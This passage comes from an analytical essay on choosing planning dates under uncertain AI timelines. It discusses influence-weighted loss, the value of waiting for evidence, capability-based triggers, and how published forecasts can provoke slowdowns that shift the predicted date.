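| Period | Importance of decisions | Weighted by influence |
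|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

Up to 2036, studying gives 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 units of impact, and starting work immediately gives 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. With the weights, studying gives about 61 and starting work gives 87. Studying goes from slightly better to much worse, and the median of the distribution moves from the end of 2034 to the beginning of 2030.

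The multiplier of 3 comes from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and according to the newsletter it could be totally wrong. But any multiplier above 1.2 leads to the same choice, so the argument only requires early work to be modestly more influential than later work.

Whether planning for an early date does more good than planning for a later one is open to dispute. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note its authors call rough, compares worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the later worlds, people who want to reduce the risks have longer to build up money, staff and understanding. The note also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more if automation came in 2035 than if it came in 2027, mainly because a rapid transition in 2027 is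 more likely to concentrate power in a few hands. On that estimate, preventing a takeover would achieve less in the 2027 world than in the 2035 world.

Combining the two estimates would shrink a threefold advantage in reducing risk before 2029 to a factor of 2 to 2.3, still well above 1.2. Forethought concludes that people who can immediately start work on preventing a takeover should probably favour the early end of a 2–10 year range, while funders should probably favour the later end. For improving the future in other ways, it favours timelines of more than ten years.

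Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that beliefs about the danger can also shift the weights in either direction. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the risk to come from unusually early arrivals and should concentrate on those, while someone who thinks it is nearly certain may see a chance of success only if AI comes late. Delaney tentatively recommends acting on the 30th percentile, which is October 2027 in the pooled Automated Coder forecast. This date is best under pinball loss if the loss per year is 2.3 times as large when the planning date is too late as when it is too early.

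Mathematically, multiplying the loss for each arrival date by a weight has the same effect as multiplying the date's probability by that weight. The weights still belong to the loss, because they describe how much a person can achieve, not what will happen. A planner who publishes the weighted date as a forecast misleads everyone whose influence differs from the planner's. The planner also risks double counting if they have already set a at nine times b because the world would be unprepared for an early arrival.

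### Waiting for better evidence

A company could postpone choosing a date and revise its choice as evidence comes in. Delaney notes that switching from a short-timeline plan to a long one is easier than the reverse, because there is time to change course if transformative AI arrives late. Ord warns that the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away until transformative AI is almost here, when only crude responses will still be possible.

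The value of waiting depends on whether the evidence comes soon enough. Suppose the milestone is either 3 or 15 years away, with equal probability, and the company will learn which in two years. The checking system takes one year to design and one to build. Each year the system is late adds 9 to the loss, and each year it sits idle adds 1.

- If the company designs and builds immediately, the system sits idle for 1 year or 13 years, for an expected loss of 7.
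- If it does nothing until the evidence arrives, the system is either a year late or exactly on time, for an expected loss of 4.5.
- If it designs the system now and waits to build it, the system is on time in both cases, and the only extra cost is paying for the design early.

If the evidence takes three years instead of two, doing nothing goes from second best to worst, with an expected loss of 9. Starting with the design is still best, at 4.5, and the remaining option has an expected loss of 7. Waiting is therefore most useful for the parts of a plan that are quick to finish and expensive to keep idle.

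The forecasts give mixed evidence about how fast people learn. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. AI Futures Project reported in April that it had moved to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. A company with equal costs that followed his forecast would have moved its deadline about two years earlier in eight months. Such revisions can also reverse. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI dates moved later in 2025, then moved earlier again.

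More data may not narrow the range. When a reader asked whether another year of evidence would reduce the uncertainty, a member of the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but could easily increase it. If progress looks slower than expected, more of the probability moves into the long right tail.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their August forecasts less than three months later, in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they estimated that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August models, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4% chance by November. All the forecasters now think that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

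They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such an AI would count as an Automated Coder. Interpolating linearly between Lifland's August quantiles gives about a 19% chance of an Automated Coder by then, so his probability has at least roughly doubled. Mowshowitz thinks the update goes a little too far and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam's figures on real-world work are a reason for more doubt.

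A company with a = 9b was already planning to finish as soon as possible, so the new forecasts don't change its plan. A company with equal costs that had followed Lifland's January 2030 date has good reason to choose an earlier one. The new forecasts are much less useful for revising a 90% quantile of 2070, because that revision depends on what happens if the expected acceleration doesn't occur.

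The company could choose a trigger instead of a date. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simple model in which AI currently makes software engineers twice as fast, the gain (the speedup factor minus 1) doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to a factor of 20. These are Kokotajlo's median estimates. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. If the checking system takes a year to build, work should start 2.4 doublings before the model reaches an Automated Coder, when engineers are about 4.6 times as fast as they would be without AI.

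A trigger adjusts automatically if progress speeds up before it is reached, but someone has to measure whether it has been reached. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 4 times, which would mean starting almost immediately. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI most useful were less likely to take part. Using a trigger turns the disagreement about dates into one about measurements, which is an improvement because better studies can settle it before the event.

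### Forecasts that change the date

The Automated Coder forecasts assume that development proceeds at full speed, but a planner has to allow for governments or companies slowing it down. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that postpones the milestone beyond the planning cap. This multiplies the pooled probability of arrival by each date before the cap by 0.7. If a = 9b, the best date moves only from January to March 2027. If a = b, it moves from December 2028 to between late 2030 and late 2032, again depending on Kokotajlo's last 10%. If b = 9a, it stays at the cap, and without a cap it would be "never".

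The forecast may help cause the slowdown. The November update argues that if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, companies and governments urgently need to pause or slow frontier development, but its dates assume that they don't. If enough people accept that argument, the milestone will arrive later than predicted, and critics may count the delay against the forecast.

When people react to a published date, the forecaster has to look for one that remains correct after the reaction. Suppose the median wait is two years at full speed, and that each year by which the announced wait falls short of ten causes half a year of delay. An announcement of x years then produces an actual median of

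2 + 0.5 × (10 − x)

If announcing a two-year wait for transformative AI leads to an actual wait of six years, announcing six years leads to four, and the relationship is linear, the only accurate announcement is about 4.7 years. If the reaction is abrupt, there may be no accurate announcement. For example, governments might ignore any forecast of five years or more but respond to a shorter one with a slowdown that extends the wait to eight years. Every announcement would then be wrong if the wait without a slowdown is under five years.

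However, accuracy may not be the forecaster's main aim, because a warning that leads to a useful slowdown is more valuable than a correct forecast that everyone ignores. The company building the checking system has little influence over whether development slows, so it can treat a slowdown as one more uncertainty. A government has to choose whether to slow development, so it needs a separate distribution of arrival dates for each choice.

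Those distributions are hard to get by asking what will happen "if there is a slowdown". Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* illustrates the general problem with an election. A bad economy may help the opposition win and then persist, so an opposition victory predicts a bad economy without causing one. Slowdowns could mislead forecasters in the same way if fast AI progress prompts them. Suppose the milestone is equally likely to be 2 or 10 years away without a slowdown, and a slowdown adds 3 years. Governments impose a slowdown in 80% of the 2-year cases and 10% of the 10-year cases. The average wait is then 5.9 years with a slowdown and 8.5 years without one, so slowdowns seem to bring the milestone closer.

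To find the effect of a slowdown, the forecaster has to compare cases in which progress was equally fast beforehand. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is studying whether AI forecasters can do this in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. A government can't rerun 2027 in this way, so it has to estimate a slowdown's effect using a model of what drives AI progress.
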